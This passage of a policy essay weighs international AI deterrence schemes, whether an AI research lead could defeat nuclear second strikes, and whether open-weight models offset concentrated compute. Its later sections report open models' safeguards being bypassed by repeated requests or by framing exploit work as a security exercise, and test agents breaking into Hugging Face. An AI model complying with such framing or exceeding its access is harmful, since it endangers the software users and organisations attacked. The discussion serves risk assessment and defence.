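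Hendrycks and colleagues also do not want the standoff to last forever. Once states could monitor one another reliably, they might allow a slow intelligence recursion under joint supervision, taking few risks and agreeing in advance how to share the benefits. The plan would then look more like the joint international projects that some supporters of a single holder favour, except that each state could still stop the work.

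### Combining deterrence with an international authority

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a variant of MAIM, would move to joint control much sooner. An international organisation would gather most of the compute for advanced AI in a few remote, closely monitored sites and develop safe AI there. Member states would use this AI for approved purposes. The model is the European Coal and Steel Community of the 1950s, which put the coal and steel industries of recent enemies under a common authority.

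The case for going beyond ordinary MAIM is that states would still compete even if their AI systems were equally capable. They could race to automate their economies and armies, and whichever removed human oversight fastest might pull ahead. Slowing the leaders would also let more countries catch up, which would create more places where something could go wrong.

Under this variant, both the organisation and its members could halt dangerous work. The organisation could cut off a country's access to its AI or compute. A minority of members, perhaps 30 per cent (15 in a group of 50), could vote to switch off a facility remotely. With that threshold, a majority could not shield a dangerous project, and one or two countries could not abuse the shutdown power. If someone captured the organisation, individual states could still attack its data centres as a last resort.

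An organisation with most of the world's advanced compute would come close to holding decisive control over advanced AI, and these powers are meant to stop it from gaining that control. They would not protect every member equally, because a small country could vote to switch off a facility, but only a few countries could destroy one that ignored the vote. Setting up the organisation would also require pressure. The plan calls for willing states to announce in advance what would make them intervene against states that refuse to cooperate. It acknowledges that a country such as Russia might otherwise escalate to missile strikes on AI infrastructure, and even to limited nuclear use, if it feared for its nuclear deterrent.

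Others expect governments to cooperate only after a disaster. In *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Shapira interviewed Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the founders of Gladstone AI, who wrote an assessment of catastrophic AI risk for the American government. Jeremie Harris thinks a treaty has no chance because the US Senate would have to ratify it. He imagines that a rogue AI cuts off power to 93 million people for a month and two million die, after which the American and Chinese presidents meet directly to arrange a slowdown. The brothers want the United States to start preparing ways to enforce such a deal. But Harris says America does not yet have the technology to verify with confidence that China had stopped, so it might not know when to enforce the deal.

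## Whether a lead in AI would become decisive

Supporters of control by a single actor and supporters of deterrence both assume that a lead in AI could become decisive. If it could not, winning the race would matter less, and rivals would have less reason to sabotage the leader.

For a lead in AI to become decisive, four things would have to happen. A country with somewhat better models would have to use them to speed up its research. The faster research would have to widen its lead. The wider lead would have to produce new weapons or enormous economic power. And these would have to overcome a rival's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Someone who gave each step a 90 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones had happened, would put the chance of decisive control at about 66 per cent. At 70 per cent a step, it would be 24 per cent. Small disagreements about each step can therefore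 produce a large disagreement about the outcome.

### How four months could become forty

Suppose the United States is four months ahead of China when AI makes American research ten times faster. By the time China reaches the same point four months later, the United States has made another 40 months of progress at today's pace, so China is 40 months behind instead of four. The gap stays at 40 months if China's research also speeds up tenfold at that point, and keeps growing if it doesn't.

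The four-month starting gap is plausible but a little short. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind in 2025, and Anthropic's *2028* described the best American models as at least several months ahead in 2026. These estimates are rough, partly because companies don't release everything they build. Wildeford and Delaney note that AI improved at a manageable pace from 2022 to 2025, without a sudden jump that would have given one country a large lead.

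The tenfold speedup is the more doubtful assumption. No developer has publicly shown anything close to it, and a company whose AI writes most of its code has not necessarily achieved it, because the remaining work can hold up everything else. If AI does a fraction *f* of the work *a* times faster, and the rest continues at the old pace, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*a*).

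If AI makes the automated work 100 times as fast (*a* = 100), automating half the work makes research only about twice as fast. Automating 80 per cent makes it 4.8 times as fast, and a tenfold speedup requires automating about 91 per cent. Experiments that have to wait for chips count as part of the work that AI does not speed up, even if a very capable AI designed them.

The table starts with a four-month gap and shows the gap four months later, assuming the rival works at today's pace throughout. Scarce chips, harder problems or theft could keep the gap smaller.

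| What happens during the four months | Gap at the end, in months of progress at today's pace |
|---|---|
| The leader's research does not speed up | 4 |
| The leader's research speeds up tenfold | 40 |
| A shortage of chips limits the speedup to threefold | 12 |
| The speedup starts at tenfold but halves every month | 19 |
| The speedup is tenfold, but the rival steals the leader's latest model after three months | 9 |

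Wildeford and Delaney think China could very likely steal an American model, though better AI might make theft easier or harder by helping hackers or defenders. If the leader kept working ten times faster, one theft would not help for long because the gap would start growing again immediately. But a rival with enough chips to use the stolen model for research could speed up too.

### Outgrowing everyone else

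A country might gain control through its economy alone. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson asks whether the leader in AI could eventually produce more than 99 per cent of the world's output without attacking anyone. He calls his conclusions speculative.

Economies have recently grown more or less exponentially, so two countries that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size. AI and robots could change this. A country could spend its output on more artificial workers, who would produce more output to spend, and its growth would speed up as its economy got bigger. Davidson illustrates this with the equation

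*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀/(1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is a country's output at the start, *t* is time in years and *k* measures how much size adds to growth. The growth rate at any moment is *k* times output. Take two economies that don't trade with each other, with outputs of 60 and 40, and set *k* at 0.001. They start out growing at 6 and 4 per cent a year. The larger one produces 69 per cent of their combined output after 10 years, 86 per cent after 15 years and 98 per cent after 16 and a half. A few weeks later the formula gives it an infinite output, so real growth would have to depart from the formula before then. The argument works only if growth continues until output doubles every couple of years. Davidson thinks it could eventually double in weeks, but he acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth much.

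Trade makes it harder for the leader to outgrow everyone else combined, because countries that trade freely grow more like one large economy. The leader would need over half of world output to do it, and the United States has about a quarter. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Davidson estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half. But if 51 equal members of a group of 100 can outgrow the other 49, 26 of the 51 could later outgrow the other 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology might hold such a bloc together.

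A leader that stopped trading would also lose access to things it can't make, such as Dutch chipmaking machines. Davidson doesn't think this would protect the other countries. Even if a sudden break in trade cut everyone's output to a third, the leader would keep its share of the total, and very fast growth would soon make up the loss.

Davidson takes copying more seriously. American AI companies would want to sell their services wherever there were factories and workers. In his example, American AI shows German workers how to build robots in German factories, and those robots build more robots in Germany. To prevent this, the American government would have to forbid profitable sales and make its own country poorer for a while. Davidson concludes that the leader probably could outgrow the world, but only if it made a determined effort to stop technology from spreading. He thinks the most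 likely version is an American-led bloc that extends today's export controls and outgrows the authoritarian countries. A country might also seize resources in space. This would do more to preserve a lead than to create one, unless a modest lead on Earth was enough to claim nearly all of them.

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expects leaks to fall sharply once AI does all the research, since no human would know the secrets and no human spy could join the project. That may be right about algorithms, but it is less convincing about robots, because a foreign buyer could take one apart to see how it works.

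Even a vast economic lead would not give a country decisive control if a poorer rival could still destroy its cities. Sam Winter-Levy, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, made this point in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. He says the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times the economic power of North Korea, yet still can't make it give way on the things it cares about most. To gain decisive control, the richer country would have to use its wealth to develop a way of stopping its rival's missiles.

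### Silos, submarines and trucks

In their interview, which followed their 2025 *Foreign Affairs* writing on AI and nuclear deterrence, Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, consider three ways to take away a rival's second strike, its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack: destroying all its weapons at once, cutting its leaders off from the weapons, and shooting down whatever it launches. They expect deterrence to survive unless AI improves very suddenly. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) thinks a large AI lead could make all three affordable by the mid-2030s.

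Missile silos are already much less safe than they were. Lieber and Press (2017), in *The New Era of Counterforce*, argue that technology is making it harder for countries to hide and protect their nuclear forces. ("Counterforce" means attacking an enemy's weapons instead of its cities.) *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, the Belfer Center's summary of their article, reports that the chance of one warhead from an American submarine destroying a hardened silo rose from about 9 per cent in 1985 to about 90 per cent in 2017.

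If each warhead had an independent 90 per cent chance of destroying its target, an attacker that fired one at each of 200 silos would leave about 20 intact. Two warheads per silo would leave two intact on average, and three would give the attacker about an 82 per cent chance of destroying all 200. Press (2023), in *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, explains that attackers could once use no more than two warheads per target because the explosions would have disabled later arrivals. Better accuracy has largely solved that problem and also permits smaller bombs. A bomb's destructive radius grows with the cube root of its explosive power, so a missile that lands twice as close needs only an eighth of the power.

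Most of this improvement came from better guidance, not from advanced AI, and it has not made a disarming strike possible. The country under attack can launch the missiles in its silos while the attacking warheads are still in the air. It may also have missiles on submarines and trucks, which an attacker has to find first. AI could make the most difference in finding them.

Submarines are the hardest to find. Seawater blocks radar and distorts sound, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. Winter-Levy thinks AI could help by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites that look for wakes on the surface. Pimpale would add satellites with lasers, which might detect a submarine as deep as 200 metres in clear weather. But a satellite would see each submarine only now and then, so underwater drones would have to follow the submarine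 between sightings. Today's drones can't operate on their own for long enough to do that.

An attacker would have to find all of the submarines. If it had a 95 per cent chance of locating each of ten submarines, and the chances were independent, it would have only about a 60 per cent chance of locating all ten. Even one missed submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads.

Hiding at sea has sometimes worked badly. According to the Belfer Center's summary, the US Navy trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol during parts of the Cold War. The Soviet submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic. Winter-Levy accepts that such periods could return, but points out that even during the Cold War periods the United States could not have destroyed every Soviet weapon at once.

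In *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster. Navies would then gain a century's worth of progress by 2040. The last of the twelve Columbia-class submarines that the United States plans to build would not yet have gone on its first patrol, but undersea sensing would already be 50 years ahead of where people now expect it to be when that submarine retires. The scenario is an illustration rather than a forecast, and a century of research might still not make the ocean transparent. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who examined how each side would respond to the other's advances and expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years.

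China and Russia also put missiles on trucks that move between hiding places. This search suits AI better, since the United States probably already collects more images and intercepted signals than its analysts can study. A truck that drives at speed *v* for a time *t* between its last sighting and a warhead's arrival could be anywhere in an area of up to π(*vt*)². At 60 kilometres an hour, that is about 2,800 square kilometres after half an hour but only about 310 after ten minutes. An attacker that found trucks faster could therefore cover the area with far fewer warheads.

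By the same formula, doubling the speed of the defender's trucks quadruples the area, which helps the defender. Roads and terrain would reduce these figures, but crews could also hide under netting or send out decoys. Winter-Levy and Lalwani stress that many of these countermeasures are cheap and don't require AI as good as the attacker's, so a country 40 months behind in AI research could still put nets over its roads.

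Chinese experts have worried for years that AI could weaken nuclear deterrence. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes a 2018 Tsinghua University report by Chen and Zhu. They thought American progress in tracking mobile launchers was making China and Russia more anxious about their ability to retaliate. They argued that even if AI didn't eliminate a country's second strike, making it less believable could be enough to start an arms race and increase the pressure to strike first. But they also thought a country could respond by strengthening its silos, deceiving the enemy's AI or attacking its sensors. An academic at Dalian Maritime University argued in 2022 that AI could reduce the danger by making early warning more reliable. These are scholars' views and don't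 necessarily reflect the Chinese government's. Many of the scholars also draw on American writing, so their views are not entirely independent evidence that the danger is real.

### Stopping the missiles that are left

If a first strike missed some weapons, the attacker would need missile defence. An interceptor has to hit a warhead travelling at perhaps 20 times the speed of sound, usually within half an hour of launch. AI could predict the warhead's path and help distinguish it from decoys. But the defender would have to learn what the decoys looked like from its rival's missile tests, which the rival could falsify. Winter-Levy mentions a possible American system that would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

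Pimpale thinks cost has been the real obstacle to missile defense. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor to stop it costs $10 million, so the attacker can always afford to add more missiles. If AI cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while missiles still cost $1 million, the advantage would switch to the defender. Whoever led in AI could then put tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

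His evidence for such a steep fall comes from the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. They spend 28 to 48 per cent of their money on research and development, and another 21 or 22 per cent on administration and sales. AI could do much of this work, but even if it did all of it for nothing, the companies would still have to pay for making and launching their products, which accounts for the other 31 to 51 per cent. A $10 million interceptor would still cost between $3.1 million and $5.1 million, several times as much as the missile. To reach a tenfold reduction, AI would have to cut these remaining costs by about 70 to 80 per cent. Pimpale thinks this is possible because parts are expensive mainly when companies make and test only a few of them. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000 even though its components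 may be worth a few thousand.

Missile defence becomes more useful after a successful first strike. If an attack destroyed 95 per cent of 300 missiles and interceptors stopped 80 per cent of the remaining 15, three would get through. One reason Press gives for taking this combination seriously is that new American naval radars are 35 times as sensitive as older ones, so a few ships can protect an area the size of a continent. He doesn't claim complete protection. A rival could avoid missile defences with a nuclear torpedo, which Russia is developing, or a bomb smuggled in ahead of time.

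The attacker might instead try to block the order to retaliate, but it would again face many backups. The American command system has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars and aircraft, and some countries have command bunkers about 700 metres underground. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to help the attacker, but also the hardest to assess. An attacker could practise only on a model of the enemy's network, since testing an attack on the real one might look like the start of a war. Pimpale doubts that anyone could completely disable a rival's early warning by hacking, though AI might find flaws that would confuse or delay it.

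Even an attack that killed all of a country's leaders might not stop it from retaliating. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that Britain has been destroyed. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system, sometimes called Dead Hand, to order retaliation if its leaders were dead. These arrangements make a surprise attack less attractive, but they also increase the risk of a launch by mistake.

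### How much certainty is enough

Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI that claimed to have found every Chinese nuclear weapon. No one could rehearse an attack on the arsenal, and the AI might have mistaken decoys for weapons. A president who believed the AI would still have to launch hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons based on that claim.

Some strategists think a first strike can be useful even if some enemy weapons survive. They consider losing two cities very different from losing 20, and think a country that could limit its losses in this way could make more believable threats. Winter-Levy says this has long been American policy. Most academic theorists disagree, arguing that even a few surviving weapons would do more damage than any government could accept. An AI lead that these theorists would not consider decisive might therefore be enough for a ruler who shares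 the strategists' view and cares little about losing two cities.

Leaders might also hesitate to kill people in the target country. Pimpale expects accurate, low-yield weapons to weaken this restraint by cutting first-strike deaths from tens of millions to tens of thousands. That estimate holds only if every part of the attack works, including the attempt to stop retaliation.

The danger is greatest if AI improves faster than rivals can adapt. Rivals would probably see a country covering the ocean with sensors or launching thousands of interceptors, and could respond before it finished. Winter-Levy is more concerned about software that gets much more out of intelligence a country has already collected. Such software could appear in weeks, and rivals might not notice. But armed forces often take years to change their plans and procedures, and even if AI did forty months of research in four,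 the results would still have to go through the same ministries and shipyards.

### Four years with the only bomb

The American monopoly on the atomic bomb, which lasted from 1945 until the first Soviet test in August 1949, did not give the United States control of its main rival. The United States had only about two bombs at the end of 1945, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. Each one took a team of specialists many hours to assemble, and only modified bombers could carry it.

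The United States was the only country with atomic weapons in June 1948, when the Soviet Union blocked the roads, railways and canals to the western part of Berlin. President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain, the type that had dropped the atomic bombs on Japan, but these planes had not been modified to carry atomic weapons. The Western powers supplied the city by air until the Soviets lifted the blockade in May 1949. The American monopoly did not prevent the blockade or stop Moscow from tightening its control over Eastern Europe. It may have made Stalin more careful, since his forces did not try to shoot down the supply planes.

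Winter-Levy attributes American restraint to political and moral limits. Leaders did not think the public would accept a surprise attack, and they did not want to start another war or look like aggressors. They also had a military reason for caution, since fifty bombs would have done terrible damage to Soviet cities but probably would not have stopped the Soviet army from overrunning much of Western Europe. In that sense the United States never had decisive control, even though the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons. The episode is good evidence that a country can have the best weapon and still be unable to dictate to another great power, but it is weaker evidence about a country that could disarm its rival completely.

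An AI monopoly might be easier to use than the American nuclear monopoly was. The United States had to build every bomb separately, whereas a country with a powerful AI could run as many copies as its chips allowed. Truman's main option was to destroy cities, but AI might let a government disable a rival's forces with few deaths, which would remove some of the reasons for holding back. It could also supply the police and administrators for an occupation. Winter-Levy points out that the United States lost in Vietnam and Afghanistan despite far better technology, but in both countries it relied on soldiers whom the public eventually wanted home.

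Everyone knew after Hiroshima what the atomic bomb could do. A government with a secret AI advantage, by contrast, would have to demonstrate it before it could frighten anyone, and its rivals would learn from the demonstration what to defend against. Its lead might also last only a few months.

### What to watch for

The best early sign that a lead might become decisive would be a lasting increase in the pace of AI research that did not come simply from buying more chips. A company's claim that AI does most of its work would be much weaker evidence. It would also matter whether China stayed several months of progress behind the United States or fell further behind once American AI took over the research. A constant lag would suggest that copying or shared bottlenecks were keeping the two countries close.

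Pimpale's argument about nuclear forces would look much stronger if the leading country could build satellites and interceptors for a tenth of today's price while its rival still paid today's price for missiles and decoys. SIPRI (2026) reports that nuclear-armed states are expanding and upgrading their arsenals, which gives an attacker more to destroy. They have many reasons for doing so, so the buildup doesn't show that governments already fear AI.

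The most direct test would be for a navy to send its own missile submarines to sea and see whether its new sensors could track all of them for months. Success would not prove that the navy could find a rival's submarines, which might use different decoys and stay close to home. The navy would also keep the result secret, so the rival would have to decide how much to fear the navy's AI without knowing whether the test had worked.

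## Whether released models can offset concentrated computing power

Open weights could keep a lead in AI from becoming decisive if released models stayed nearly as capable as the leader's and the people resisting the leader had enough chips to run them. Recent tests suggest released models are only months behind, but the gap in chips is much larger.

### How far behind released models are

In May 2026 Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, estimated that the best open models were four months behind the best closed ones, whose developers do not release the weights. They compared models on an index that combines the results of many tests. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, they took the best open model then available and found the latest date on which it would have matched the best closed model. They recalculated the scores many times from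 random samples of the test results, and counted an open model as matching a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations. Under a stricter test, which required the open model's main score to be higher, the lag was six months.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar lag in hacking ability that July. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes testing models on 70 short tasks, some suitable for a technically minded novice and others for an expert. The models also had to attack a simulated company network, a 32-step job that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well on the short tasks as the best models from four months earlier. On the network, it got only as far as a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek's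 V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks and did worse on the network than a model seven months older. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for the open models of 2025.

The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model equal to a six-month-old American model overall and to a four-month-old one on hacking.

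Later estimates of the lag range from about two to seven months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives that figure for GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) uses a different general index and finds that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when the Chinese company Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. The lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model, so by 3 December it was 93 days.

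A model a few months behind the best can lack a dangerous ability that they have. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test on 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser. The best American models built attacks that could take over the target in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 built no such attacks. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent overall on the test, against an American average of 76.2 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

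The true gap is probably larger than most of these estimates, because they compare publicly available models. Suppose a company finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and an open model matches it in August. The measured lag is four months, but the company has had that ability for seven. Developers of open models may also prepare them for well-known public tests. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private tests and suggests that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

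So an actor that relies on released models to resist the leader should expect to be at least four months behind, and quite possibly eight or more. That lag might be tolerable at today's pace, but each month would matter far more if AI took over AI research.

### Who has the computing power

Segal estimates that in May 2025 the United States had five times China's share of the world's AI computing power, and all other countries together had about 10 per cent. If the estimate Anthropic cites is right about how far Huawei is behind Nvidia, China will struggle to close the gap with its own chips.

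Companies seldom publish how many chips they own, so each company's share is harder to estimate. The amount of computing used to train their models gives some idea. The table uses estimates from Epoch AI, which calls the ones for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative.

| Model | Released | Weights | Training compute (10²⁴ operations) | Score on Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | Closed | 500 | 147.4 |
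| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | Closed | 66 | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Open | 4.2 | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | Open | 5.8 | 148.2 |

Kimi K2.5, released about six months after Grok 4, scored slightly higher with roughly one eighty-sixth of the training compute. It came close to GPT-5 with about one eleventh of GPT-5's training compute. Developers with far fewer chips have therefore still been able to catch up with last year's models.

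As training methods improve, each level of ability gets cheaper to reach. Some followers may also have trained their models on the outputs of the leaders' models, as Anthropic alleges. A leader seeking control could make this copying much harder by keeping its best model private.

### Two countries with the same model

Even when two countries have equally good models, the one with more chips can run more copies. Suppose a country with a million AI chips and a country with ten thousand both download the same model, and each copy needs ten chips and does the work of one skilled person. The first country could run 100,000 copies and the second 1,000.

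| | 10,000 chips | 1,000,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Copies running at once | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Time for a project that is 90 per cent divisible | 100 days | 11 days |
| Chance of success at a task that works one time in ten | 10% (1 attempt) | Over 99.9% (100 attempts) |
| Time to check 2,000 programs for flaws | 2,000 days | 20 days |

A hundred times the computing power would not let the larger country finish every research project a hundred times sooner. If a 100-day project includes 10 days of steps that must happen in order, those steps would still take 10 days, while the other 90 days of work would take less than one. The larger country could instead run a hundred projects at once, each at the smaller country's pace, if it had that many worth doing.

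More computing power can also make the same weights more capable. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports on tests by Lyptus Research, which measured the length of hacking tasks, in hours of human work, that a model could complete with a 50% success rate. When the researchers let GPT-5.3 Codex read and write five times as much text, the length rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. The length might not keep rising at that rate with a hundred times as much text.

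Repeated attempts also help an attacker. Kimi K3 completed AISI's simulated attack in one of ten tries. If each try had an independent one-in-ten chance of success, an attacker that made a hundred tries would almost certainly succeed at least once. But early failures might alert the defenders of a real network, and the simulated network had none.

For cyber defence, suppose the smaller country can check one large program a day for flaws, and both countries depend on the same 2,000 programs. The smaller country would need about five and a half years to check them all, and the larger one would need 20 days. If the larger country wanted to attack, it could find most of the flaws long before the smaller one repaired them. The smaller country could start with its most important programs and share the work with other countries. A hundred countries of its size would have a million chips in total,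 and one country's repair to a common program could protect all of them. The attacker's extra chips would help it less once its opponents had repaired most of the flaws.

Open weights probably help the smaller country most in a dispute over access. If the larger country cut off its AI services, the smaller country would still have 1,000 AI workers, while a country that depended entirely on those services would have none. The smaller country could therefore refuse many demands that it would otherwise have to accept. But the larger country could lend 10,000 chips to each of ten other governments and still have 900,000, so it would have far more to offer anyone whose support both countries wanted.

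### Who can cut off access

A developer can withhold a model from the public. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyberattacks without human help, and gave access only to organisations it trusted to defend important software. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that these organisations found more than 10,000 flaws before attackers had a comparable model. This was a good use of a few months' lead, but Anthropic decided who got the protection. A government seeking control could use the same arrangement to help its supporters repair their systems and leave its opponents exposed.

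A provider's safeguards can also block legitimate users. When AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face asked closed models for help, but their safeguards blocked the requests. It then defended itself with an open-weight GLM model, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese article on an analysis by the research firm RedMonk. Because the model's weights were open, nobody could deny Hugging Face the use of it.

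Governments can also restrict the use of released models. In late July 2026, within a week of Kimi K3's debut, the White House suggested it might ban American companies from using Chinese models or impose sanctions. It accused Chinese companies of copying American models by training on their outputs. @IT reports that 235 companies had signed a letter opposing restrictions on open models by that weekend. A ban would have kept many American businesses from using Chinese models, but it would not have deleted the copies people already had.

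Export controls on chips don't affect weights that have already been downloaded, but they limit how many copies a country can run and whether it can train a successor. Even one copy of a large model needs expensive hardware. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. At one byte per parameter, the weights alone would fill 2.8 terabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has.

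The supply of new open models also depends heavily on China, which produces nearly all of the best ones. *Red Lines* (2026), an American report on Chinese AI, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release capable open models, so a change of policy at one company would not end the supply. But Beijing supports several of them through an $8 billion fund, according to @IT, and it might be able to make them all stop. On 3 December 2026, the best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the best closed model on the index that Raschka used, compared with 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Without the Chinese models, the lag might have been almost twice as long, unless a model from another country filled the gap. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* describes the release of one candidate, Large 4 from the French company Mistral.

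Someone also has to pay for training. @IT lists commercial reasons for giving a model away. Nvidia wants to sell more chips, IBM wants to sell consulting, and Alibaba and Google want cloud customers. Start-ups such as DeepSeek and Moonshot have a harder time explaining how they will recover the cost. Meta has already moved from its open Llama models to a closed one, Muse Spark, while Moonshot and Alibaba have put stricter licences on their largest models.

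Nvidia may be the most dependable of these sponsors, because it benefits when many different customers run AI on chips they own. Nvidia and the start-up Reflection recently released models that companies can run on their own servers, as PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready* reports. But Nvidia also sells chips to the companies with the leading closed models, and it would have to consider their reaction before releasing a model good enough to replace theirs.

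### What release makes possible for attackers

A developer can't recall a model's weights after releasing them. AISI points out that the developer also can't watch for misuse or ban users.

Many users wouldn't need to alter the weights to get past a model's safeguards. AISI found that DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task but agreed after a few repeated requests. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the joint British and American tests. Fasano and colleagues used simple methods to get around GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, and the same methods failed against Claude. Fasano's team works for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has long argued that open models are risky, but the government tests found similar weaknesses in other open models.

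An experiment that Epoch AI published in October 2026 suggests how much an unsophisticated attacker could do. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) asked GLM-5.3 to study security fixes for Firefox that its developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model built working attacks against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, though the researchers spent more than $100,000 in total, much of it on setting up and testing their methods. They told GLM-5.3 that the work was a security exercise, and no provider's safeguards stopped them. Their attempts to build similar attacks on Chrome failed after they had spent about as much.

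These experiments measure what an attacker could do, but not how often criminals do it. They also involve software, where a capable model can do most of the work itself. Someone making a biological or nuclear weapon would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, so success at hacking does not show that released models have made those weapons equally easy to build.

### Whether defenders can keep up

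Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos calls this overstated, because a hospital cannot change its methods in a week as a criminal group can. Both could be right about different victims, since Hugging Face has engineers who can run a large model during an emergency, while a hospital may wait months for a supplier to update its equipment.

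The Firefox experiment supports Papadatos's concern about speed. Firefox and Chrome now send out updates every week, but GLM-5.3 never had more than two days to build an attack, and its fastest took 12 hours. In this case the defenders had already found and repaired the flaw, so a better model would not have helped them much. They needed to deliver the repair sooner or keep it private until it was ready to deliver. The experiment also improved Firefox's security, because the researchers reported another flaw that GLM-5.3 had used, and Firefox's developers repaired it on 27 October.

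Ament and colleagues do not say whether open models will help attackers or defenders more overall. This probably depends on how quickly an organisation can act on what a model finds. If a large power attacked, well-staffed banks and software companies might use open models to hold out while slower organisations, such as hospitals and local electricity companies, failed.

### Staged release, early access and public computing

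According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai published GLM-5.3's hacking scores but held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. Adding two weeks to a lag of about four months does very little harm to opponents of a dominant actor. It also gives defenders very little time, since many organisations could not update all their systems in two weeks. A six-month delay would help defenders much more, but the open model would be well out of date by the time it was released.

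Defenders get more time to prepare before an open model catches up if the leading closed developers give them access first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as a chance for defenders to prepare, so shortening it would give opponents of a dominant actor better tools but leave everyone less time to repair their systems. Early access is consistent with the case against a single holder only if someone other than the developer or its government helps choose the recipients. Otherwise, a country's hospitals might get access last because of an unrelated trade dispute.

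Rules for early access also have to cover the models that most need review. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary cyber-risk reviews cover certain closed models but apparently not open ones so far. Outside review may do the most good before an open release, because nobody can reverse the release afterwards.

Publicly owned computers would address the difference in chips more directly. In the example of the two countries, the smaller one would need 90,000 more chips to reduce the gap from hundredfold to tenfold. If we assume, for illustration, that each chip and its share of the building and power supply cost $40,000, the total would be $3.6 billion. A rich country or a group of smaller ones could afford that, but the larger country could respond by buying more chips, and an export ban could block the purchase.

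Public money would go further on shared defence. AISI estimated that a long attempt at its simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, and about $85 with the closed models used for comparison. If searching for flaws cost about the same, $1 million would pay for more than 21,000 long searches with GLM-5.2. A public body could look for flaws in software that hospitals, banks and water companies all use, and publish each repair when it was ready. This would make all of them harder to attack, even if the body had a smaller budget than the leading company. The same money would do much less for a country trying to keep up in weapons research, where rivals would not share their results.

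### How to tell whether openness prevents control

Widespread use of open models is weak evidence that they prevent any one actor from controlling advanced AI. @IT reports that on OpenRouter, a service that gives companies access to many models, Chinese models' share of business use rose from 4.5 per cent in early 2025 to 63 per cent in the first week of July 2026. Customers clearly find these models useful, but a dominant state could let everyone use models from six months ago and keep a much better one for its own army and intelligence services.

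A more informative test would have one team use released models to defend a copy of a power grid or payment system against a team with a newer, unreleased model and a hundred times as many chips. If the defenders kept the system running for months, open weights would look like a real obstacle to control. If they only slowed the attack, open weights would look more like a way to delay control. The test should include organisations with few technical staff, since a government that could shut down hospitals and water supplies might be able to force compliance even if every software company withstood its attacks.

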